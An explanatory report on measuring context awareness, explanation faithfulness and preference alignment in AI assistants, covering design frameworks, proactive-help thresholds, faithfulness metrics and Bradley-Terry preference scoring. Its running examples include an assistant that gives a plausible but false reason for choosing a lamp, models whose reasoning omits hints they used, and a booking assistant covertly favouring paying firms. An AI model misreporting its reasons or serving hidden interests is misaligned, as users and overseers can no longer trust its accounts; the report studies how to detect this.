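# Measuring context awareness, explanation faithfulness and preference alignment in AI assistants

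## What relevance, trustworthiness and adaptiveness mean in an assistant

An AI assistant is a program that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language, such as to draft a letter, book a train or control the devices in a house. Most current assistants run on large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in training. Researchers who evaluate assistants count how often they complete a task correctly. They also want to know whether the help suits the moment (relevance), whether a user can rely on what the assistant says about its own behaviour (trustworthiness), and whether the assistant adjusts to the person using it (adaptiveness).

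A household assistant controls two lamps in a room, a floor lamp beside an armchair and a small lamp on a far windowsill. One evening its user sits down in the armchair with a book and says, "It's too dark to read." If the assistant switches on the windowsill lamp, it has misjudged the situation. It could also switch on the right lamp but give a false reason, saying it chose the lamp closest to the chair when it actually picks whichever lamp comes first in its list of devices. Or it could choose the right lamp and give the true reason, but set the lamp to full brightness, although this user hates bright light and has turned it down every evening for a month.

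An assistant can fail at any one of relevance, trustworthiness and adaptiveness without failing at the other two, so each needs its own test. Relevance is how well the help fits the situation. Researchers usually measure it as context awareness, which is how well the assistant uses facts about the user's surroundings, activity and history to decide whether and how to help. Trustworthiness is a broad term, but for explanations it means that a user can rely on what the assistant says about itself. Researchers test it by checking whether those explanations are consistent and faithful. Adaptiveness is adjustment to a particular person. It is usually measured as preference alignment, which is how well the assistant's behaviour matches what this user wants rather than what users want on average. This three-part division is a convenient way to organise work from several fields rather than an agreed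 standard, and existing frameworks use different categories.

### What counts as context

Schilit and Theimer introduced the term "context-aware" in 1994 for programs that adapt to their location, to nearby people and objects, and to changes in any of these. In *Understanding and Using Context* (2001), Dey objected that such a list gives designers no way to decide whether anything missing from it counts as context. Dey instead defined context as any information that helps to "characterise the situation" of an entity, where an entity is any person, place or object relevant to the interaction, including the user and the application. A system is context-aware if it uses context to give the user relevant information or services, and relevance depends on the user's task. A later text, *Context Awareness and Mobile Devices*, broadened the definition of an entity to include the environment around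 the user and the application.

Dey gives the example of an electronic guide for an indoor tour. Weather is not context because it does not affect an indoor visit, but the presence of companions is, because the sites they visit may interest the user too. The distinction is usually less clear in practice. Heavy rain, for example, might become context if it kept visitors inside for an extra hour and made a longer route suitable. Applying the definition to any single fact therefore requires already understanding the task.

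In the living room, the armchair and the open book are context under Dey's definition. So is the user's dislike of bright light, because it also characterises the user's situation. The definition does not separate surroundings from preferences, and practitioners have confused the two. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of 18 guidelines in 20 popular products. One guideline called for contextually relevant information and another for learning from the user's behaviour. Participants mistook the first for the second six times, mostly because they took preferences to be part of the relevant context. The team then reworded both, tying the first to the user's "current task and environment" and the second to learning "over time".

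That wording separates relevance from adaptiveness well enough, though a user's history can matter to both. The fact that the user put this book down ten minutes ago is context, which bears on relevance, while a month of dimming the lamps is evidence of a preference, which bears on adaptiveness.

### Design frameworks and where they differ

Designers usually call the list by Amershi and colleagues the Microsoft guidelines. It began as 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research papers, and five of the final 18 apply directly to the lamp. Guideline 3 is to time actions and interruptions by the user's current task and environment, and Guideline 4 is to display information relevant to that task and environment. Guideline 11 is to give the user access to an explanation of why the system behaved as it did. Guideline 13 is to learn from the user's actions, and Guideline 14 is to limit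 disruptive changes as the system adapts.

Participants in the study reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Guideline 3 was among the guidelines most often rated "does not apply", since several of the products acted only on request. It matters much more for proactive assistance, where the assistant helps without being asked. Guideline 11 was among the most often broken. One participant complained that a navigation app always called its route the best without giving criteria. Another app labelled its route as the fastest, and a participant rated that as a clear success. But the participant could not tell from the label whether speed had in fact decided the route, so a product can appear to meet Guideline 11 with a false explanation.

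*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta, describes what an agent should be able to do and leaves the interface to designers. The name stands for six capabilities: actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety. Actuation, disambiguation and personalization mainly reduce friction, and the other three mainly make the system trustworthy. Context awareness isn't listed separately; part of it falls under evaluation, which includes tracking the overall situation, and part under disambiguation, which means clearing up unclear requests. *ADEPTS* defines personalization as the ability to resolve what a user means without having to ask. For example, asking "Which lamp?" is disambiguation, whereas a personalized assistant would set the right lamp to the right brightness without asking.

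Each capability has tiers. Personalization starts with accepting a written profile, moves to learning preferences within one session and then across sessions, and ends with predicting the user's next goal. Transparency starts with showing code and instructions, moves to giving reasons in words, and ends with exposing the model's internal mechanisms. D'Oro and colleagues illustrate the middle tier of transparency with a faithful chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer). Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than Guideline 11 because the stated reasons must be the real ones. The tiers are a starting point for building tests, but they don't specify how to establish that a chain of thought is faithful.

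Much of this guidance works best for users who can see what the system did. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider blind and visually impaired people, who often cannot. They drew 778 task instances from 417 publications on assistance for these users, and they argue that agents serving them need "accessibility alignment", meaning that an agent's objectives, behaviour and ways of interacting should fit the users' abilities, constraints and lived experience. When an agent reports that a crossing is clear, a blind pedestrian has no immediate way to check before stepping out. Errors do more harm, spoken output competes with street sounds, and a camera that helps with reading also records private rooms and papers.

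Under these conditions, Hu and colleagues would judge an assistant that reads medicine labels by its accuracy on critical fields such as the dose, how often it invents critical information, and how well it declines to answer when the label is unreadable, rather than by overall text-recognition accuracy. Their framework covers goals, interaction, risk and the whole life of the system, including updates that make it worse unnoticed. Accessibility alignment concerns what a population of users can perceive and verify, whereas preference alignment concerns one person's wishes, and two blind users may want quite different things from the same agent. Hu and colleagues concede that published tasks may underrepresent what people do outside research settings, and that their framework still needs validation in long deployments.

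The frameworks differ most visibly in how they classify a badly timed suggestion. The Microsoft guidelines treat it as a failure to read the current context. ADEPTS would count it under personalization, where the highest tier is foreseeing what the user will want next. Hu and colleagues class poorly timed information as cognitive overload, which becomes a safety problem when it distracts someone from a hazard. A score for "context awareness" or "personalization" therefore means little unless its makers specify which behaviours it covers.

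### Trust and trustworthiness

Amershi and colleagues discarded the idea "build trust" because they judged it too vague to design for directly. It is vague partly because "trust" can refer to both a state of the user and a quality of the system. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) define trust as an attitude of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. A friendly, humanlike manner can raise trust without making the system less error-prone, and a user can distrust an assistant that deserves more trust. Designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which means that users follow the assistant when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

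Manzini and colleagues also separate trust in competence, meaning the skills for the job, from trust in alignment, meaning aims that fit the user's values and interests. Their example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows their tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Such an assistant might be very good at booking while putting those companies' interests ahead of the user's. Because this fault originates with the developer, Manzini and colleagues treat developers as a second object of trust alongside the assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) has the same division.

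Some philosophers think it is a category error to talk of trusting machines, because machines have no motives and no commitments they could betray. Manzini and colleagues answer that people experience trust towards machines anyway and can be harmed as a result, and that AI systems are too unpredictable for "reliance" to be an adequate term.

Questionnaires can measure the two kinds of trust separately. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant for Reddit posts, includes items on whether the assistant has the expertise to analyse a post, and separate items on whether it is honest and has the user's best interests in mind. High ratings on these items show what respondents think of the assistant, but they are not evidence that it has expertise or good aims.

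Faithful explanations help people judge whether an assistant deserves trust, but they don't make it trustworthy. Manzini and colleagues define an assistant as trustworthy if it is capable and aligned, and they don't include explanations in either condition. Suppose the holiday assistant truthfully says that it picked a hotel because the hotel paid. The explanation is faithful, but it gives the user a good reason to stop using the assistant. Skill, safety and privacy need separate tests.

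### Faithful, plausible and consistent explanations

In this report, an explanation is anything an assistant says about why it answers or acts as it does, whether it says so beforehand or afterward. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. Explanations are consistent if they remain compatible when someone repeats or rewords the same case.

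The lamp example shows that an explanation can be plausible and consistent without being faithful. The assistant lights the floor lamp because it is first in the device list, but tells the user that it is the closest one. That reason is plausible because anyone would accept it, and it is consistent if the assistant gives it every evening. A few changes would show that it is unfaithful. If the user moves the armchair to the windowsill and repeats the request, the assistant still lights the floor lamp, even though another lamp is now closer. If the user reorders the device list, the assistant's choice changes. The faithful answer would have been "it was first on my list", which most users would find absurd.

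Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this view from Jacovi and Goldberg, whose 2020 paper contrasted faithfulness with plausibility. If an assistant weighed both distance and list order but mentioned only distance, its explanation would be partly faithful.

Consistency is easier to check than faithfulness, but it is not a reliable substitute. If the assistant cites distance on Monday and the warm colour of the bulb on Tuesday, both explanations may still be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs, and different explanations, for identical inputs, so the two choices may have had different causes. Matching explanations prove little either, since an assistant can repeat the same stock excuse. According to *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025),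 Parcalabescu and Frank have argued that many current tests of faithfulness actually measure forms of self-consistency.

The word also has a more technical use. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), self-consistency is an internal match between a model's decision and its explanation, computed from how much each part of the input contributed to the decision and to the explanation. Readers cannot see this match. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, some from the original models and some from models trained to improve the match, and found the two sets about equally convincing, with averages of 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3.

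An explanation can cite evidence and still be untrustworthy. *Grounded but Misleading* (2026) examines AI explanations of why a message might be a scam. Some explanations that played down the risk still scored highly for grounding in evidence, apparently because they referred fluently to details of the message. Human raters and language models both seem susceptible to this mistake.

Faithfulness is hard to score because nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Formal conditions for faithfulness exist, but they also depend on assumptions.

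### How a property becomes a number

Relevance, faithfulness and preference alignment are abstract, so any measurement of them depends on how they are defined. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) notes that broad concepts such as reasoning or fairness have several reasonable definitions, which often leaves it unclear what an evaluator should measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a method from political science to address this. The evaluator starts with the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by the word, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The definition names indicators, the observable quantities that will stand for the concept. The evaluator then develops instruments, such as instructions for human raters or a scoring rule, and uses them to take measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups,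 for instance, an evaluator might list linguistic patterns such as likening a group to an animal, have people count each pattern in a system's outputs, and add up the counts.

A test's construct is the concept it is meant to measure. For the household assistant, the construct might be relevance in requests about light, and one possible indicator is whether the assistant lit the right lamp. Somebody must decide which lamp is right. The test's designer could fix a rule, such as the lamp nearest to the speaker. Outside observers could label each case, the user could give a verdict, or the evaluator could watch whether the user gets up and changes the light. These sources will sometimes disagree. For example, the nearest lamp may shine into the eyes of someone asleep on the sofa, which the user would notice but a rule about distance would miss. The user is the natural authority on preferences,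 but faithfulness has no set of correct answers to score against.

Reliability is how stable a measurement is when someone repeats it or another rater takes over. Giraldo and Sacchi (2026), in *From Technical Performance to Assistive Validity*, reviewed 16 ways of evaluating AI-based technology for people with disabilities. The two researchers separately coded each one on seven dimensions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the same rules in much the same way, but it doesn't establish construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it claims to measure. The nearest-lamp rule, for example, is reliable because it would return the same score on every run, but it isn't valid because it would give the assistant credit for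 waking the sleeper.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several forms of evidence for validity, including content validity, which requires a measure to cover every relevant aspect of the construct, and discriminant validity, which is in doubt when scores vary with something other than the construct. A test that records which lamp came on, but never whether the user wanted help, has weak content validity. A preference score that rises whenever answers get longer partly measures length. Wallach and colleagues add that validity established in one setting must be checked again in another, which clearly applies to a test developed with sighted users and then given to blind ones.

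Of the 16 approaches that Giraldo and Sacchi reviewed, 15 explicitly covered the person, mainly through satisfaction, acceptance, trust and similar reactions. Only three explicitly evaluated properties specific to AI, and two tracked outcomes in everyday life over time. Acceptance scales are designed to predict whether people will adopt a technology. Giraldo and Sacchi warn against reading them as evidence that people control it, since a person may like and trust a system they cannot correct or stop.

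Collecting judgments from real people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use language models instead. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, and its reliability is uncertain. A simulated user is a language model given a person's profile and instructed to act and rate as that person would. In *ProPerSim* (2025), for example, a simulated user is placed in a simulated home, and an assistant tries to satisfy it with timely, personal suggestions.

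## Formal definitions of timely help, faithful explanation and preference

A household assistant detects that its user has sat down to read as the room is getting dark. Turning on the lamp without being asked might be welcome, or it might spoil the dusk the user was enjoying. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a rule for deciding whether to act in such cases, and recent work on proactive assistants still builds on it. Researchers have also defined faithful explanation and preference precisely enough to compute them. All of these definitions rest on assumptions about users or models, so the reliability of any score depends on how well those assumptions hold.

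### When to help without being asked

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that analysed each email its user opened and offered to bring up the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut also needed a rule for deciding, from that probability, whether to act.

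There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or stays silent. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting is

p × (utility of wanted help) + (1 − p) × (utility of unwanted help)

and the expected utility of silence is

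p × (utility of missed help) + (1 − p) × (utility of rightly staying silent).

The program should act when the first sum is larger. Call the difference between wanted help and missed help the gain, and the difference between rightly staying silent and interrupting the cost. Acting is then better when p × gain is larger than (1 − p) × cost, which rearranges to

p > cost / (cost + gain).

If an unwanted interruption loses 3 points and welcome help gains 1, the threshold for acting is p = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, where p is the probability that help is welcome. At p = 0.8, the expected value of acting is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 higher than that of silence, and at p = 0.7 it is 0.2 lower. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a loss of 30 and a gain of 10 would give the same threshold.

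Context affects both sides of the inequality, because it informs the estimate of p and changes the utilities that set the threshold. The threshold rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missed help does more harm. A test of context awareness therefore covers only part of the decision if it just checks whether the assistant guessed the user's goal.

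LookOut could also ask the user first. Suppose a question has a utility of 0.8 when the user wants help, slightly less than immediate help, and −0.5 when they don't. Asking is then better than staying silent when p is above 0.38, but acting is better than asking only when p is above 0.93. An assistant that can ask first should therefore act immediately in fewer cases.

Help can come too early even when the user wants it. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling tools, and found that this time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

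### Where the threshold rule runs into trouble

The rule needs calibrated probabilities: among all the moments when the assistant estimates 0.8, the user should want help in about 80%. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how much this matters for language models. They split p into the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. Their assistant speaks up when the acceptance probability reaches

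cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of a miss).

With costs of 3 and 1, the threshold is again 0.75 if the need is certain, and it rises to 0.86 if the need is only 50% likely.

ProactiveBench contains recorded streams of events from coding, writing and daily life, with 233 clips held out for testing. Fu and colleagues used it to test several thresholds, first on a model with uncalibrated probabilities. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7 on F1, which combines the share of offers that were wanted with the share of wanted offers that the assistant made. A threshold derived from the costs scored 46.8. F1 ignores the cost ratio, so a cautious rule could score lower and still serve users well. However, the false-alarm rate also rose from 28% to 40%, when a cautious rule should have lowered it. The probabilities were a poor guide to which moments called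 for help. Training the model to estimate need and acceptance separately raised F1 to 85.1, and a final calibration step raised it to 86.6.

When the assistant relied on acceptance alone, its false-alarm rate reached 62.5%. Fu and colleagues explain that users often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. This is a problem for evaluators because acceptance is the easiest thing to log. Three language models voted on the labels in these experiments, and the results matched the consensus of human volunteers on 89.1% of 229 sampled events. Assuming fixed penalties for errors is another simplification, since failing to offer help, for example, does more harm as a deadline approaches.

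The basic rule also treats silence as final, although an assistant that stays silent now can still help a minute later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the best available action with the full value of waiting. With the costs above and p = 0.8, acting now is worth 0.2. Suppose that in a minute the assistant will know for certain whether the user wants the lamp, and that help a minute late is still worth 0.9. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the assistant should stay silent even though p is above the threshold. The paper also shows that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is guaranteed to be optimal only under restrictive conditions, because the content and risk of the proposed action matter too.

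Tang and colleagues also remove unauthorised actions, and actions with too high a chance of severe harm, before comparing any utilities. If permission were just another term in a sum of utilities, a large enough expected benefit could outweigh the fact that the user never authorised a purchase. The assistant may still ask for permission.

An interruption cost of 3 is an assumption about one user, and another user may barely notice interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) avoids choosing a number by reporting how much a user would have to value attention for two ways of behaving to be equally good. If one assistant earns a task reward of 0.9 using 4 units of attention, and another earns 0.8 using 2 units, the extra 0.1 of reward takes 2 more units, so the break-even value is 0.05 per unit. Users who value their attention more than that are better off with the assistant that asks less.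 For benchmark results, this seems more honest than a single score that hides a guess about interruption costs.

### What would show that an explanation is faithful

No similar rule exists for explanations, and researchers can test their faithfulness only indirectly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, but left it to later work to determine whether those assumptions are true.

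The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different accounts of two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation is also unfaithful if it implies decisions the model doesn't make. For example, "I always choose the nearest lamp" is unfaithful if the assistant lights a lamp across the room instead of a nearer one.

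According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An assistant that makes the same choice for two nearly identical requests should therefore explain both in much the same way. Many consistency tests are based on this assumption.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Under this assumption, an evaluator can delete the parts listed as important in the explanation and check whether the decision changes. Suppose an assistant chooses between two lamps and cites distance as its reason. If hiding the lamps' positions never changes its choice, the explanation fails the test. Independence is doubtful in practice, since distance may matter only when both lamps are working.

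Tests built on these assumptions can refute faithfulness with one counterexample, but proving it could require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, instead of showing that yet another method is unfaithful.

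Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

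### Whether varying answers break the assumptions

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the model assumption cannot hold for language models, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

The variation comes mostly from how these models produce text. They assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software then makes a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes that a temperature of zero should, in theory, give the same output every time. Hardware effects can still change the result, though, and some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature at all. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports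 three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

The objection invalidates tests that rely on a single run. Suppose an assistant picks the floor lamp 70% of the time and the windowsill lamp 30% of the time, whatever the prompt says about distance. An evaluator runs it once, deletes the distances and runs it again. The two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and each time they do, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that distance mattered. With 100 runs of each version, this mistake would be unlikely, because the floor lamp would come up about 70 times in both. If distance did matter, deleting it might lower that count to 30.

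The model assumption can be repaired in the same way, by defining "the same predictions" as the same probabilities over possible answers. A model whose answers vary from run to run then still counts as making the same predictions. This definition requires the evaluator to sample repeatedly, and each run may contain its own reasoning and so need its own explanation. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a language model's reasoning requires such resampling.

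Some evidence suggests that randomness need not overturn results from more controlled conditions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) concerns models that settle on an answer before their written reasoning ends. Its main experiments always took the most likely next token. A follow-up repeated two of them with random draws at a temperature of 0.6, on 60 problems with three samples each. In one set-up, 93% of problems got the same answer in all three samples, and in the other the consistency score was 0.75. Accuracy moved by less than 7 percentage points, and the original pattern remained. This is reassuring for these two small models, but three samples are too few to estimate the probabilities for any one problem.

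The model assumption has a worse problem, unrelated to randomness. Two assistants could give the same answer in every case but reason differently. For example, one could calculate the distance to every lamp while the other looks the answer up in a stored table.

*From Plausible to Actionable* objects to the other assumptions too. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be similar for the model. An evaluator can partly correct for this by also making meaningless edits and counting only the additional effect of meaningful ones. Models also sometimes keep their answer when the relevant input is gone. For example, a model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed. *From Plausible to Actionable* treats this as a weakness of deletion tests, but concedes that it can also be evidence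 of unfaithfulness, because an explanation that attributed the answer to the deleted words was wrong about what the answer depended on.

### Following information from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition for models that write a chain of thought before they answer. In a faithful case, everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so by way of the written reasoning. In an unfaithful one, some of it takes a shortcut directly from prompt to answer. They derive three requirements:

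- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where A is the answer, C is the chain of thought and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the reasoning leaves two lamps equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it leaves no doubt, the entropy is 0.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing. Formally, I(P; A | C) is close to 0, where P is the prompt and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
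- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so that altering the reasoning would alter the answer.

None of these can be measured directly in a large model, so Jia and colleagues approximate them. For sufficiency, they give the reasoning to a separate reference model and compute how uncertain that model is about the answer. They use a separate model because it would be circular to have the model under study evaluate its own text.

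Two methods measure the other two requirements, completeness and necessity. The first blocks part of the input while the assistant produces its answer and uses KL divergence to measure how far the answer probabilities shift. If the assistant gives the floor lamp 90% with everything visible and 50% with the prompt hidden, the divergence is 0.53 bits, which suggests a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Hiding the reasoning instead measures necessity. The second method uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. The prompt's share of the total sensitivity indicates incompleteness, and the reasoning's share indicates necessity.

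To check these metrics, Jia and colleagues needed two models that differed in faithfulness by an outside standard. They put hints into difficult science questions and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a good metric should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

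| Property | What the metric computes | Faithful reasoning should score | Ordered the two models as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A reference model's uncertainty about the answer, given the reasoning | Low | Yes |
| Completeness | Shift in the answer when the prompt is hidden | Low | No |
| Completeness | Prompt's share of the gradient | Low | Yes |
| Necessity | Shift in the answer when the reasoning is hidden | High | No, reversed |
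| Necessity | Reasoning's share of the gradient | High | Yes |

The hiding metric for completeness is also less reliable when a model is nearly certain of its answer, because the KL divergence then depends heavily on that certainty and no longer cleanly tracks the shortcut. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, but computing them requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of many commercial assistants keep private. For those assistants, an outsider can apply the hiding method to a reference model, although the necessity score then measures how much the reference model depended on the reasoning, which may be quite different from how much the assistant did.

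Three successes out of five is encouraging, but the check is weaker than it appears from the table. It compares only two models, which differ in size and training as well as in how often they mention hints. The two gradient metrics are shares of the same total, so when one rises the other tends to fall, and their agreement is close to a single result. A model that writes more also has more reasoning tokens to add up, so length alone could raise its necessity score.

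Jia and colleagues call the requirements logically independent, but perfect sufficiency guarantees completeness, because if the reasoning removes all uncertainty about the answer, the prompt has none left to remove. An explanation can also meet all three requirements and still give a false reason. Suppose the household assistant writes, "The floor lamp is closest to the armchair, so I will use it." It wrote "floor lamp" only because that lamp comes first in its device list, and it then lights whichever lamp its text names. The text determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the text would change the lamp, so all three requirements hold even though the assistant did not choose the lamp for the reason it gave. The information-flow account tests whether the answer passes through the reasoning. To test whether the stated reason is the real one, an evaluator still has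 to move the armchair and see whether the assistant's choice changes.

It also doesn't apply to explanations given after the fact. Rewriting an explanation can't change a lamp that is already on, so no such explanation could be necessary in this sense.

### Turning choices into preference scores

Evaluators often measure preference by showing people two answers and asking which is better. To turn many such choices into scores, they usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out, every item has a score, and

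probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring item a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves these chances unchanged. The evaluator looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, ranks models this way. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, whose scores for possible replies guide a language model's training.

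The formula assumes that all items fit on one scale, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. It cannot represent circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry compresses the results for all 45 pairs of ten assistants into nine free numbers.

The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who is choosing, which is a more serious problem for adaptiveness. Suppose 60 users prefer assistant A nine times in ten, and 40 users prefer assistant B nine times in ten. If everyone makes one comparison, A wins on average 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 58 times out of 100. The fitted model puts A ahead by a gap of 0.32, a mild preference, but every user has a strong preference, with a gap of about 2.2 in one direction or the other. If all 100 users must have the same assistant,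 A is the right choice by majority, but it is the wrong choice for 40 of them. Giving each group its favourite would satisfy the users' preference in 90% of comparisons.

The pooled result can't show whether users are split, because one hundred users who each preferred A 58% of the time would produce the same total. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator needs several choices from each person, which large datasets often lack. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that LMArena's January 2024 data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. It also cites a proof that one comparison per user is not enough to recover a model's average utility across the population.

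Average utility can favour one option while the majority favours the other. If 60 of 100 users choose A nine times in ten and the other 40 choose B 99 times in 100, A wins about 54% of comparisons. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 40 favour B by a gap of 4.6, and the average across all 100 users favours B by about 0.5. Strengthening a preference that is already strong barely changes the vote, because a person who already chooses B nine times in ten can change only the remaining tenth of their choices. The average assumes that one person's scores are comparable with another's, which is debatable.

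*Differential Voting* (2026) confirms that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a single pair of options recovers the majority's choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that with more options, the model ranks them by Borda count when the people choosing differ in ways the data don't record. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others. Because Borda count is an old voting rule, fitting the model amounts to holding an election, though few of the voters know the rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how training then shifts a language model towards replies with higher Borda scores.

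*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a down to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, opinions are more mixed, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce identical results for every pair of models, so Bradley-Terry ranks a, b and c on top in both. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the first will see only the three models they like least.

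Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability to catch this. A top-k list is stable if, for each model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a top three the limit is one third, so the list of a, b and c is unstable because 40% of users prefer f to all three. Local stability protects large groups within one shared ranking, but a user with unusual tastes may still find nothing suitable on the list. For that user, an evaluator needs an individual ranking.

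### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and interests

An evaluator can apply the Bradley-Terry formula to any set of choices, but different kinds of choice support different conclusions. A stated preference is what someone says they want. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's behavior. A person's interests are what would be good for them, whether or not they ask for it or choose it.

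LookOut used both stated and revealed preferences. Its users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly, and the program also learned from which messages led them to open the calendar. In the living room, the two kinds of preference could conflict. A user might tell the assistant to keep the reading lamp bright because their eyes get tired, and then dim it every evening. Their stated preference is for bright light and their revealed preference is for low light, but neither shows which setting is better for their eyes.

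Revealed preferences depend on what the assistant offered, so they are less objective than they look. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant receives a rejection after a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent, it gets no sign of whether the user needed help. An assistant trained to maximise acceptance will favour moments when people are likely to say yes, and may overlook people who would have benefited at other times. Similarly, a vote between two answers shows which one someone preferred at the time, but little about how they would feel after a month with the assistant that wrote it.

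Tang and colleagues therefore give long-term benefit its own term in the assistant's utility, separate from immediate success at the task. They treat acceptance, engagement and trust as observations that need interpreting, and warn against automatically maximising them. The user must also endorse the benefit, which prevents developers from substituting their own idea of what is good for people. The equation includes this benefit but doesn't determine its value, so for the lamp, somebody would have to ask the user after a few weeks whether the light had helped.

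## Context awareness in simulated homes and first-person recordings

A user points at one of two lamps and says, "Turn that off." The words alone don't identify the lamp. Most tests of context awareness use situations like this one. Researchers set up a scene whose facts they know, such as where the lamps are, which are on and where the user is pointing. They then either add a request that can't be carried out without those facts, or leave the request out and see whether the assistant notices that the user needs help. Finally, they grade the assistant's answer or check the state of the devices.

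A test of context awareness can easily include requests that an assistant can fulfill without using the context. If the room has only one lamp, for example, an assistant can turn it off without looking at the user's hand, and the test measures little more than speech recognition. Researchers can guard against this by including some requests that name the device outright, or by removing a cue to see whether the score falls.

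### Requests that depend on the room

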